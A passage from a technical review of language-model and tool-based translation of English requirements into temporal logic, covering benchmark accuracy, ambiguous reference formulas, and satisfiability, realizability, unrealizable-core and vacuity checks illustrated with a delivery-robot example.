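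nl2spec, a tool that Cosler and colleagues published in 2023, works with fragments. As Newcomb and Ochoa describe it, the model returns a formula and a list that pairs pieces of the sentence with pieces of the formula. For the delivery robot, the list might pair "eventually docks" with F dock. If a pair is wrong, the user corrects it and the model tries again. Req2LTL, the tool in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), has the model break a requirement into a hierarchy of parts before translating it.

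Other tools restrict or check what the model writes. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small models that run on local machines. While the model writes, a program blocks symbols that the LTL grammar doesn't allow. A parser then checks the result, and a satisfiability checker looks for conflicts between requirements. The tool also adds similar solved examples to the prompt, which helped most in getting the meaning right. With Mistral-Nemo, grammar rules and blocking raised the share of syntactically valid formulas from 51% to 86%, but the share of correct formulas fell from 31% to 27%. Adding solved examples raised the share of correct formulas to 67%.

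The conflict check can expose a mistranslation. Given "every request must be granted", "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made", LTLGuard produced

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬request ∧ F request.

The middle part should be G ¬granted. No trace satisfies the formula as written, so the checker reported a conflict. An engineer who looked into it would find the error. When the second sentence was "requests are never granted", one version of the tool translated each sentence correctly but joined them with "or". The resulting formula is satisfiable, which hides a real conflict.

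*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier instead of generating text. The classifier answers fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid and which place that is, and software then fills in a formula like F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. Every output is syntactically valid, but the translator can produce only formulas that the questions cover. A second version chooses one operator at a time and can handle nested formulas. In *LTLCodeGen* (2025), GPT-4o writes program code that builds a syntactically valid formula.

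A model can also write structured English, such as FRETish, which software then converts to a formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses an intermediate language in which G becomes "always" and U becomes "until". The conversion to LTL is mechanical, so if the model leaves out "always", the formula lacks the G. The published rules also lose brackets, since (p ∧ q) U r and p ∧ (q U r) both become "p and q until r". The software presumably keeps the brackets, because it passed a round-trip test on 15 million formulas.

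### Valid, equivalent and intended

One sentence in nl2spec's test set is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." Let a mean that a door is closed, b that a window is closed, and c that an alarm sounds. The test's reference formula is

G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c),

which requires an alarm if either one is open. The sentence could also mean

G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c),

which requires an alarm only if both are open. In the trace {a}, the door stays closed, the window stays open and no alarm sounds. This trace violates the first formula and satisfies the second.

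Both formulas are syntactically valid, and so is G c, which matches neither reading. Software such as the Spot library tests equivalence by checking whether a formula accepts exactly the same traces as the reference, so the second formula counts as wrong. Agreement with intent depends on what the writer of the sentence meant. If the writer wanted an alarm only when both are open, the second formula is right, and a translator that matches the reference is marked correct when it is wrong.

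LTLGuard's translation of the sentence depended on its solved examples. It matched the reference when the examples included a near-copy of the sentence, and followed the other reading when they didn't. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with the near-copy, the translation changed too. After they removed overlapping examples, LTLGuard wrote valid formulas for 35 of the 36 sentences in the test set. Of these, 18 matched the reference, and the team accepted another five as other plausible readings.

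Reference formulas can be questionable even for simple sentences. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", Andresel and colleagues expected G F safe, which requires the system to be safe infinitely often. The model's answer, F safe, is closer to the English. In the rover test by Schön and colleagues, the reference for "stay out until" commands is ¬p U q, which requires the rover to eventually reach q. A model that uses W (weak until), which doesn't require reaching q, is marked wrong even if the person giving the command would prefer W.

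*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tries to score intent more directly, for a related logic about what groups of agents can achieve. If a formula does not exactly match the reference, a language model judges whether it preserves the intent. The translation of an ambiguous requirement must cover all its admissible readings, which rewards translators for exposing the ambiguity. However, the judge may misread a requirement in the same way as the translator.

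### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Two more benchmarks test models on larger sets of sentences. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, turned them into English using fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the sentences. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) built VLTL-Bench by filling 43 templates with phrases about a warehouse, a rescue mission and traffic lights.

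| Source and date | Model | Test | Scoring rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 599 mine rover commands | Equivalence | 97.2% / 96.2% |
| Same | Same | 678 mobile robot instructions | Equivalence | 91.0% / 88.5% |
| Same | Same | 1,992 sentences, many with nested operators | Equivalence | 74.0% / 73.3% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, August 2026 | GPT 5.2 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 unstructured software requirements, five tries each | Human judgment | 83% / 75% |
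| Bayat and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 / GPT-5.5 | 5,900 sentences from random formulas | Equivalence | 69.0% / 66.8% |
| Same | Same | VLTL-Bench requirements | Equivalence | 76.2% / 73.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah, May 2026 | Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | Requirements from 13 domains | Equivalence | 28% |
| Andresel and colleagues, March 2026 | Qwen2.5-14B in LTLGuard | nl2spec's 36 hard sentences | Equivalence / any plausible reading | 50% / 64% |
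| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, December 2025 | GPT-4o | 112 aerospace requirements | Semantic correctness | 44% |
| English and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.1-mini in nl2spec | VLTL-Bench, with propositions already marked | Equivalence | 88–92% |
| Same | nl2spec with the best available components | VLTL-Bench, from raw English | Correctness of the final formula | 30–35% |

The two VLTL-Bench results from 2025 differ so much because the harder test requires a translator to first find the phrases that stand for propositions and then match each one to a variable in the system, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" to *wine_glass*. GPT-4.1-mini matched at most 34% of the warehouse propositions correctly. Accuracy from raw English ranged from 26% to 60% across the three tools that English and colleagues tested.

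The November 2026 results are the most recent, but the test made the task easier in some ways. The prompts included rules, examples and the available propositions, and a language model had paraphrased the rover commands. Each large model ran only once. The classifier by Schön and colleagues, which is small enough for a laptop, scored 95% on the rover test, 80% on the robot instructions and 66% on the third test.

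Faulty test sentences can lower a model's measured accuracy. Bayat and colleagues checked the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. They did not check paraphrases that at least one model got right, so the corrections could raise scores but rarely lower them. Accuracy still fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The third test by Schön and colleagues uses data from the same project but a different set of sentences, so the rise from 69% to 74% does not measure progress between models.

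### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

None of these studies gave models the prompts from the LTL surveys and labelled the answers with the surveys' code book. The survey data are public, so this comparison would be fairly easy to run. For now, the evidence consists of individual errors and categories that only partly match.

Models do leave out the outer G. For "p and q should not be both true", LTLGuard produced ¬(p ∧ q), which constrains only the first state. Newcomb and Ochoa print a formula by GPT 5.2,

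(f ∨ ¬a) → X e,

which constrains only the first two states. They counted all 30 answers to that requirement as correct. If the requirement is a standing rule, as most software requirements are, the human graders supplied the missing G in their heads, just as survey participants did when reading formulas.

It is unclear how often this happens. Newcomb and Ochoa found that 18 of roughly 115 wrong answers from six models were missing a temporal operator, but they did not report which one. A model may also omit G because the English does not state it. In VLTL-Bench, the reference formula for a sentence beginning "If prop_1 holds and prop_2 holds next" starts with G, although the sentence has no "always".

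There is less evidence on conditions placed at the wrong state. For "After p, always q", LTLGuard wrote G(p → X G q), where the reference was G(p → G q). The trace {p} {q} satisfies only the model's version, because q starts one state after p. The model applied the consequence one state later than the reference, which is a reasonable reading of "after", whereas people in the surveys tended to apply a consequence one state too early.

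Some model errors resemble the students' reading of "will turn on" as a change from off to on. When GPT-5.4 translated requirements into STL in *ReasonSTL* (2026), 30 of its 75 wrong answers turned phrases like "rises above" into invented operators such as *rise* or *fall*, although the requirement only compared a signal with a threshold. GPT-4o made a different error in the aerospace test. It left out an "until", so its formula never allowed a calculation to stop.

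Other errors would not show up in a survey about three coloured lights. Newcomb and Ochoa labelled 32 answers as missing part of the requirement and 29 as having a badly formed proposition. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, e and h. A typical answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where p means that override is permitted. This permits override in normal operation but never forbids it under e or h. Only 17% of answers to this requirement were correct.

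Small changes in wording can also change the formula. Without LTLGuard's additions, Qwen2.5-14B correctly translated "Every request is eventually granted" as G(request → F granted). But it translated "Every message is eventually delivered" as G F delivered, which a system violates if nobody ever sends a message.

### When the model can see the program

A model often has access to the code that its specification is meant to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), using ACSL, a language for specifying C programs. They gave three models programming problems with human-written solutions. In 903 cases the solution was wrong, but they did not tell the models. A specification faithful to the problem should make the verifier reject these solutions.

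The three models each wrote a valid and faithful specification for only 24% to 26% of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, wrote valid ACSL for 81% of them, while the other two did so for 54% and 57%. Its share of faithful specifications was barely higher, however. In total, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass, 111 because they followed the program's faulty behaviour and 74 because they were too weak to catch it.

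The result probably understates GPT-5.5's ability. Software classified the specifications by running test cases. It could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's, so those did not count as faithful. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 of its specifications faithful, while the software judged 7 faithful. For the other models, the two counts were much closer. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning.

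Feedback from the verifier raised GPT-5.5's successes from 110 to 166 out of 500 when the program was correct, but its successes fell slightly, from 256 to 251, when the program was wrong. The same risk applies to temporal logic, where a model that reads the delivery robot's controller could copy a gap from the controller into the formula.

Low scores for generated specifications can also reflect how hard they are to check. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 164 tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28%. But success required a model to prove that the specification accepted every correct test case, and Gemini could do this for only 30% of expert-written specifications. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues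 (2026) found that three of four prompting methods scored 0% on model checking, partly because of file and directory errors.

### Would better models be enough?

People who expect better models to solve the problem can cite rapid progress. In 2023, nl2spec with the model Codex translated 44% of its 36 hard sentences correctly without help. Two years later, GPT-4.1-mini got about 90% right on marked sentences from VLTL-Bench, which takes most of its templates from those 36. Claude Opus 5.5 now gets 97% of rover commands right, far more than students or researchers got right in the first LTL survey, though the prompts were different. A model can also handle ambiguity by listing several readings for the user to choose between with a tool such as PICK.

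The opposing argument is that the sentence leaves out some of the information needed to write the formula. The words alone don't determine whether the alarm should sound when only the window is open. A model can infer a likely answer from context, but only the user can confirm it. When users could correct nl2spec's fragments, accuracy with Codex rose from 44% to 86%.

Even when the error rate is low, a reviewer has to find the wrong formulas. An accuracy of 91% on 678 robot instructions means 61 wrong formulas. If each requirement has a 97.2% chance of being right and errors are independent, a specification with 30 requirements has only a 43% chance of containing no error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026) reported that no study had achieved a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The rover result has an error rate below 10%, but the rover has a fixed list of 36 propositions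 and a small set of command types.

The two arguments mostly concern different errors. Better models should make fewer mistakes with operators, but they can't remove the need to find out what the user wants. The person's job then shifts from writing formulas to checking them, and in the LTL surveys, people also made mistakes when reading formulas, though fewer than when writing them.

A reviewer who is shown English instead of LTL can still approve the wrong formula. Bayat and colleagues ask users to approve a sentence that software generates from the formula by fixed rules. Those rules translate U as "holds until", so a user who thinks the awaited event may never happen could approve a formula that requires it to happen.

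## Checking that a specification can be satisfied and implemented

Software can test a specification before anyone reviews it, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The first tests need only the formulas and a list of the propositions the system controls. They can show that a specification allows no trace, excludes no trace, contains redundant parts or requires something no controller could do.

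### Five checks and their order

| Question | How a tool answers it | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is each formula satisfiable? | Search for a trace that satisfies it | G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) |
| Is its negation satisfiable? | Search for a trace that violates it | G(dock → F dock) |
| Can all the formulas hold together? | Search for a trace that satisfies their conjunction | G(low → F dock), G ¬dock and F low |
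| Does one formula imply another? | Search for a trace that satisfies the first and violates the second | G(low → X dock) makes G(low → F dock) redundant |
| Is the whole specification realizable? | Search for a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does | G(grant ↔ X request) |

The first formula is an answer from the LTL surveys. It requires the blue light to be on in every state and off in the next state, so the light would have to be both on and off in state 1.

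A specification can also be satisfied by every trace, so that it doesn't constrain the system at all. Someone who wants a robot to return to its dock after every visit might write G(dock → F dock), but F includes the present, so each visit counts as its own return. The formula should be G(dock → X F dock).

In *LTL satisfiability checking*, Rozier and Vardi (2007) recommend testing each formula, its negation and the conjunction of all formulas for satisfiability. They point out that every design passes model checking against a formula that is always true, and that such a formula is certainly a mistake.

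The conjunction needs its own check because formulas that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group. Suppose the robot must dock whenever its battery is low, a safety rule bans it from the dock, and the battery will run low at some point. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but no trace satisfies all three.

Redundancy is a weaker warning. G(low → X dock) already implies G(low → F dock), so deleting the second formula would change nothing. The author may have restated a requirement on purpose, or may have meant the one-step deadline to apply only during deliveries. *MightyPPL* (2025) describes a similar test for a single formula in a logic with time limits, which looks for parts that are always true, never true or already implied by the rest.

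The order of the checks matters because a failure in an early check makes the later results useless. For example, an unsatisfiable formula implies every other formula, and no controller can satisfy it.

### How a solver decides satisfiability

One way to check whether a formula is satisfiable is to translate it into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a trace one state at a time. The automaton's own states record what the formula still requires, and some of them are marked. The automaton accepts a trace if its run passes through marked states infinitely often. The formula is satisfiable if the automaton has a path from its start to a loop that contains a marked state.

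The automaton for G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) first reads a state with blue on. In the next state, the X requires blue to be off and the G requires it to be on. No state meets both requirements, so the run stops and the automaton accepts nothing.

Rozier and Vardi show that an ordinary model checker can also check whether a formula φ is satisfiable. The user gives it a "universal" model, which can produce every possible trace, and checks whether all of the model's traces satisfy ¬φ. Any counterexample is a trace that satisfies φ. If there is no counterexample, φ is unsatisfiable.

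Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and LTLf. The memory a solver needs grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but the running time can grow much faster. Some formulas, such as G(X dock), are satisfiable only on infinite traces, so the solver has to use the logic in which the formula will be used.

Solvers vary in speed and reliability. Rozier and Vardi tested eleven translation algorithms and found that tools building the automaton state by state were clearly slower than symbolic tools, which represent many states at once. Many of the slower tools also gave wrong results without warning. *SAT-Based Explicit LTL Reasoning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) presents a solver built on top of software for propositional logic, which significantly outperformed the LTL solvers of the time.

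*STLSat* (2026) presents a solver for STL formulas with bounded time intervals and discrete time steps. The solver is fastest when it runs several methods in parallel. The paper also reports that an earlier method used a shortcut that could produce wrong answers, which is a reason to confirm important results with a second solver.

An LTL solver can sometimes determine whether a timed formula is satisfiable more quickly than a solver for timed logic. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes this approach and applies it to formulas that people wrote in a usability study. Removing the deadline from "eventually within 5 seconds" weakens the requirement, so if the untimed version is unsatisfiable, the timed one is too. Removing the time limit from "always for 5 seconds" strengthens it, so if the untimed version is satisfiable,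 the timed one is too. Other cases require a solver for timed logic.

### Realizability as a game

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it, but a controller must meet its specification for every sequence of inputs. Tools therefore treat realizability as a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment sets the inputs and then the system sets the outputs, without knowing future inputs. The rounds together form a trace. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that guarantees a satisfying trace whatever inputs the environment chooses.

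Suppose the environment controls *request* and the system controls *grant*. The formula

G(grant ↔ X request)

is satisfiable, for example by a trace with no requests and no grants. But it requires the system to grant exactly when a request will arrive one step later. The environment can wait for the system's choice and then do the opposite. If the system grants, no request follows, and if it doesn't grant, a request arrives. Either way, the formula is false after two states.

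The author may have wanted each grant to come one step after a request, which is written G(request ↔ X grant). That version is realizable because the system only has to remember the previous input.

Checking realizability is much harder than checking satisfiability. Realizability for full LTL is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Many tools therefore accept only GR(1), a fragment of LTL with faster algorithms. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Each describes the initial state, restricts every step, or requires something to happen infinitely often.

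*Natural Synthesis* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with conventional tools for full LTL. The best conventional tool in a 2025 competition solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems, with an hour for each. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 on its first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of feedback from a model checker, but only 123 with its reasoning turned off. For each problem, it had to write either a working controller or an environment strategy that defeats every controller. The model checker verified each answer, so a wrong verdict on whether a controller exists could not count as a solution.

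### Shrinking a specification to its core

A verdict of "unrealizable" alone gives an author with thirty guarantees little help in finding the error. An unrealizable core narrows the search to a set of guarantees that no system can achieve together, although removing any one of them makes the rest achievable. An unsatisfiable core does the same for formulas that no trace can satisfy together. BLACK, the solver that Andresel and colleagues used to check their translations, returns either a satisfying trace or an unsatisfiable core.

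Consider a delivery robot with five guarantees. The environment controls *low* and *call* (a customer calls), and the robot controls *dock* and *deliver*.

1. The robot starts at its dock: dock
2. It keeps returning to the dock: G F dock
3. One step after a low reading, it is at the dock: G(low → X dock)
4. Every call leads to a delivery: G(call → F deliver)
5. It cannot deliver while at the dock: G ¬(dock ∧ deliver)

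The specification is satisfiable, since a robot that stays at its dock meets all five if the battery never runs low and nobody calls. But it is unrealizable. To find a core, a tool can remove one guarantee at a time and check the rest:

| Guarantee removed | Guarantees left | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Unrealizable | Leave 1 out |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Unrealizable | Leave 2 out |
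| 3 | 4, 5 | Realizable: deliver in every state and never dock | Put 3 back |
| 4 | 3, 5 | Realizable: stay at the dock and never deliver | Put 4 back |
| 5 | 3, 4 | Realizable: dock and deliver in every state | Put 5 back |

The core is guarantees 3, 4 and 5. If the battery is always low and customers always call, the robot can never leave its dock to deliver.

The core does not determine the repair. The owner could weaken guarantee 3 to G(low → F dock), which lets the robot alternate between docking and delivering. Or the owner could keep guarantee 3 as it is and add the assumption that the battery will not stay low forever, G F ¬low. Both changes make the specification realizable, but they require different behavior from the robot.

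In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) attribute this method of discarding guarantees one by one to Cimatti and colleagues. Later tools save time by trying to discard whole groups of guarantees at once. Maoz and Shalom's own algorithm first shrinks the set of goals that must recur forever, because checks with fewer of these goals run faster. On student specifications that took an older method more than ten seconds, their algorithm was over ten times as fast as that method.

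A specification can also have several cores. In one example, a lift must visit each of three floors infinitely often but may not move up without a request. If nobody presses a button, it has to stay on the ground floor. The specification has six cores, all of which contain the rule against moving up without a request. An author who wants to make the specification implementable by changing only one guarantee therefore has to change that rule.

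Of 40 unrealizable specifications that students wrote for Lego robots, 28 had more than one core and four had at least 100. A typical core contained about five guarantees, less than a fifth of the total. Maoz and Shalom did not test whether engineers find the cores useful.

### Counterstrategies

A core identifies which guarantees conflict, and a counterstrategy describes how the environment can force the system to violate at least one of them. For G(grant ↔ X request), the counterstrategy is to send a request exactly when the system did not grant in the previous step.

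*Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009) presents a method in which the user plays the role of the system against the counterstrategy. Because counterstrategies can be large, the method simplifies the specification first.

Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, built both kinds of explanation into LTLMoP, a toolkit that turns structured English into robot controllers. It highlights the English sentences involved instead of showing formulas. It also reports whether the robot can deadlock, meaning it reaches a point where it has no legal move, or livelock, meaning it keeps moving but never reaches its goal.

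In a hide-and-seek example, the robot must switch to hiding when it finds the other player and must never hide and count at once. The environment can signal that the robot has found the player while the robot is still counting. The rules then require the robot to start hiding but don't let it stop counting, so it has no legal move.

The example also appears to contain a mistake. Under a heading about keeping the robot's roles separate, one English sentence forbids the robot from being found while seeking, but the formula next to it forbids the robot from counting while seeking. If the formula matched the English, a realizability check would expose the problem, because the environment could report the robot found while other rules require it to keep seeking.

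Their livelock example has a robot that must keep visiting the porch of a house. It may not enter the kitchen if it senses a person, or the living room if it senses a fire. It never senses both at once. The robot starts on the deck, where a person blocks the way through the kitchen. If it goes to the bedroom instead, the person disappears and a fire blocks the living room. If it goes back to the deck, the person returns. The user plays the robot by clicking on a map, and after a few moves can see that the environment can trap the robot forever.

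Some counterstrategies do not need to react to the system. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) distinguishes a fixed list of inputs that defeats every system from a strategy that depends on earlier moves. The fixed list is easier to read, but none exists for G(grant ↔ X request), because for any list of requests, some system would happen to grant at the right times.

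### Do explanations help people repair specifications?

The best evidence comes from *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023), which followed a university class for a semester. Twenty students worked in pairs to specify controllers for robots, a vacuum cleaner and a road junction in Spectra, a language based on GR(1). They learned what Spectra's constructs mean but not how synthesis works. Twelve percent of the specifications they committed were unrealizable. This figure understates how often they ran into the problem, because some pairs checked each change and fixed any problem before committing.

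Five of the ten pairs described cores or counterstrategies as helpful. One pair specified a junction that had to let waiting cars drive eventually. From the first core, they saw that permanent fog would prevent this, so they added an assumption that the fog would keep clearing. From the next, they saw that permanent roadworks were also a problem, and they added a similar assumption. From a third, they learned that fog followed by roadworks could still block the cars.

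The last problem resembles the fire and the person in the robot's house. G F ¬fog and G F ¬roadworks are both true even if fog and roadworks alternate so that one of them is always present. The cars need moments with neither to keep recurring, which is G F(¬fog ∧ ¬roadworks).

Explanations were less useful for larger specifications. One pair got a core of 14 guarantees and had to wait at least half an hour for each check. Another gave up on a counterstrategy with more than 200 states. Some pairs went back to disabling parts of the specification by hand and restoring them one at a time.

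Professionals have had similar trouble. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), the developers struggled to trace a problem back to the specification from a counterstrategy with 3,735 states. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016) reports that a user who plays against a counterstrategy may, in the worst case, write the whole controller by hand before finding the mistake.

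*A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* offers a more compact form of counterstrategy, but Ma'ayan and Maoz left it out of their class because they didn't consider the tool ready. The class had no comparison group, so the study shows when students found explanations useful but not how much time they saved or how many errors they prevented.

*INPROVF* (2025) uses a language model to repair a robot's specification after an assumption turns out to be false. Because the model may fail to interpret a formal counterstrategy, software first condenses it into a short English description of what went wrong.

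Even a perfect repair tool may find several valid repairs for the same specification. In an example from *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), the system must switch on an output infinitely often, but may do so only when input *a* is on or input *b* has been on for two states in a row. This becomes realizable under either of two assumptions, neither of which implies the other: that *a* or *b* is on in every state, G(a ∨ b), or that *a* is on infinitely often, G F a.

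The compromise G F(a ∨ b) is weaker than both assumptions, and it allows the environment to switch *b* on in every second state and never switch *a* on. The output then has to stay off forever. Someone who knows the real environment has to choose between the two stronger assumptions.

### Assumptions that hide a failure

A specification with assumptions requires the system to meet its guarantees only if the assumptions hold. Adding an assumption can therefore make a specification realizable without improving it. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes a tool that derives possible assumptions from a counterstrategy and leaves the user to confirm them. This confirmation matters because, for example, assuming that no request ever arrives makes G(grant ↔ X request) realizable, but only by a system that never grants anything.

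Some assumptions are impossible to meet. Raman and Kress-Gazit give the example of a robot that must visit the porch and must never be on the porch. The specification assumes that a whistle is both sensed and not sensed at the same time. Since this assumption is always false, every controller satisfies the specification. The synthesis algorithm returned a single-state controller that keeps the robot where it is forever. LTLMoP warns the user about such controllers.

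Other assumptions are possible to meet, but the system can prevent the environment from meeting them. Suppose the robot starts with a low battery and must dock whenever its battery is low, G(low → F dock). Its author makes two reasonable assumptions:

- A low battery stays low while the robot is away from its dock: G((low ∧ ¬dock) → X low)
- The battery does not stay low forever: G F ¬low

The robot can satisfy this specification by never docking. Its battery then stays low forever, which violates the second assumption, so the robot no longer has to meet its guarantee. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018) calls such specifications non-well-separated.

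The author should instead assume only G F(¬low ∨ ¬dock), which means that the battery will not stay low forever if the robot stays at its dock. The robot can't violate this assumption by staying away from the dock, because the formula is true whenever the robot is away infinitely often.

To detect faulty assumptions, a tool can replace all the guarantees with "false" and check realizability again. No system can satisfy "false", so if a controller still exists, either the assumptions are impossible to satisfy or the controller can force the environment to break them.

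Six of the ten pairs in Ma'ayan and Maoz's class mentioned non-well-separation. It was less common than unrealizability but harder to notice, because the tool still produced a controller. One pair's specification was realizable, but none of its guarantees held when they ran it.

Another pair had assumed that a robot's engine fault would be gone in the same state in which the robot reached its starting point. But the environment moves first in each round, before the robot's move is determined, so the robot could break the assumption by moving there during a fault. The pair fixed this by requiring the fault to be gone one state later.

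Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert offer another remedy in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*. Their synthesis method produces controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even when the specification would allow them to.

### Wrong formulas that pass

All ten pairs in the class found bugs in realizable, well-separated specifications that they had believed were correct. One pair had written the rules for a "freeze mode" as assumptions instead of guarantees. The mistake affected neither check, so the pair noticed it only later.

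Common errors from the LTL surveys, such as writing low → F dock without the G, would also pass these checks. The formula F(r ∧ X G ¬r) would pass too if the system controls the light.

The swapped propositions in the grant formula were detectable only because they required the system to predict an input. The swapped version of the robot's requirement, G(dock → F low), is realizable by a robot that never docks, even though the robot can't control whether its battery runs low again.

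## Checking that a specification is not satisfied trivially

Suppose an engineer builds a model of the delivery robot but forgets to make its battery drain. A model checker confirms that every trace of the model satisfies G(low → F dock). This doesn't show that the robot docks when its battery is low, because *low* is never true in the model and the formula would hold even if the robot never docked.

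Satisfiability and realizability checks can't detect that a specification is satisfied trivially, because they don't use the model and there is nothing wrong with the formula itself. A vacuity check changes parts of the formula to see whether any of them makes no difference to the result. A coverage check changes the model instead, to find behaviour that no formula constrains.

### Testing whether part of a formula matters

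Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi define vacuity in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*. A subformula ψ does not affect a formula φ in a model if replacing ψ with any other formula never changes whether the model satisfies φ. The model satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and at least one subformula of φ does not affect φ.

Nobody can try every replacement, but if ψ occurs only once, a single replacement is enough, and the polarity of ψ determines which one. An occurrence is positive if it is inside an even number of negations and negative otherwise. The left side of → counts as being inside a negation, so in G(low → F dock), *low* is negative and *dock* is positive.

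If a positive part becomes harder to satisfy, so does the whole formula. Nothing is harder to satisfy than "false", so a model that satisfies the formula with "false" in place of *dock* will satisfy it with anything else there. For a negative part the direction reverses, and the hardest replacement is "true". The robot's formula needs two tests:

| Replacement | New formula | Simplified | If the model satisfies it |
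|---|---|---|---|
| *dock* by false | G(low → F false) | G ¬low | The battery never runs low, so docking did not matter |
| *low* by true | G(true → F dock) | G F dock | The robot keeps docking anyway, so the battery did not matter |

The engineer's model satisfies G ¬low, so the original result was vacuous. F dock made no difference to that result, and neither did the *dock* inside it, so neither needs a separate test.

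A failed test is useful too, because the model checker returns a counterexample. Once the engineer has made the battery drain, G ¬low might fail on the trace {} {low} {dock} {}. This trace satisfies the original formula because the robot docks after its battery runs low. It also violates G F dock, since the robot never docks again. Researchers call such a trace an interesting witness. Even though verification succeeded, it gives the author a concrete run to compare with what they meant.

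### Vacuous passes at IBM

In 1994, Beatty and Bryant described the simplest case of trivial satisfaction, in which the trigger never occurs, and called it antecedent failure. In 1997, Beer and colleagues presented an efficient way to detect trivial satisfaction, or vacuity, more generally, though only for a restricted class of formulas.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes the IBM team as reporting that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The team added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. For the robot, the design might ignore the battery sensor, the specification might use a proposition that nothing ever sets, or the model of the environment might have a battery that never drains.

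The 20% is a share of all the specifications, including those that failed. If half of them had failed, 40% of the passes would have been vacuous. The figure is a rule of thumb from one laboratory, and it applies to first runs, when models and formulas are least refined. It does not measure how many vacuous formulas remain at the end of a project.

Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to more expressive logics and to every part of a formula. Chockler and colleagues credit them with showing that "true" and "false" are the only replacements needed when a subformula occurs once.

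### When a proposition occurs twice

The shortcut fails if a proposition has both a positive and a negative occurrence. Take the rule that the robot, once docked, stays docked:

G(dock → X dock).

Replacing both occurrences of *dock* by "true" gives G(true → X true), and replacing both by "false" gives G(false → X false). Both formulas hold in every model, so a test with these two replacements would classify the rule as vacuous in every model that satisfies it.

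Beer and colleagues' definition allows any formula as the replacement, but it has a different weakness. Suppose the model has a single state, {dock}, which repeats forever. Any formula about *dock* then has the same truth value throughout the trace, so replacing both occurrences of *dock* with such a formula always leaves the rule true. The definition therefore classifies *dock* as having no effect on whether the rule holds.

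Now the engineer adds a blinking light to the model. Replacing *dock* by *light* gives G(light → X light), which fails when the light goes off. The rule is no longer vacuous, although the robot's docking has not changed. Armoni and colleagues objected in 2003 that irrelevant additions like this should not affect whether a rule counts as vacuous.

Their alternative, trace vacuity, replaces the subformula with a new proposition that can be true or false at each position of a trace, independently of everything in the model. Because its value can change from one position to the next, the docking rule is not vacuous in *dock*, with or without the light. For LTL, detecting this kind of vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking.

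Gurfinkel and Chechik found that in branching-time logics such as CTL, trace vacuity is also too sensitive to irrelevant changes. They proposed another definition, bisimulation vacuity, which agrees with trace vacuity on LTL, so an author who writes only LTL can use trace vacuity without considering the other definitions. Detecting bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for full CTL, but they identified useful fragments in which it is no harder than model checking.

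### Vacuity without a model

Authors often write requirements before anyone has built a model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it is then not obvious what vacuity should mean, because the usual definition refers to a system.

One option is to apply the same replacements and check whether the new formula is equivalent to the old one. If it is, every system that satisfies the formula satisfies it vacuously. This test exposes several wrong answers from the LTL surveys, all of which are satisfiable:

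| Wrong answer | Part replaced by false | Result, equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|
| G r U ¬r | G r | ¬r |
| G g U G ¬g | the first G g | G ¬g |
| F b U F b | the first F b | F b |
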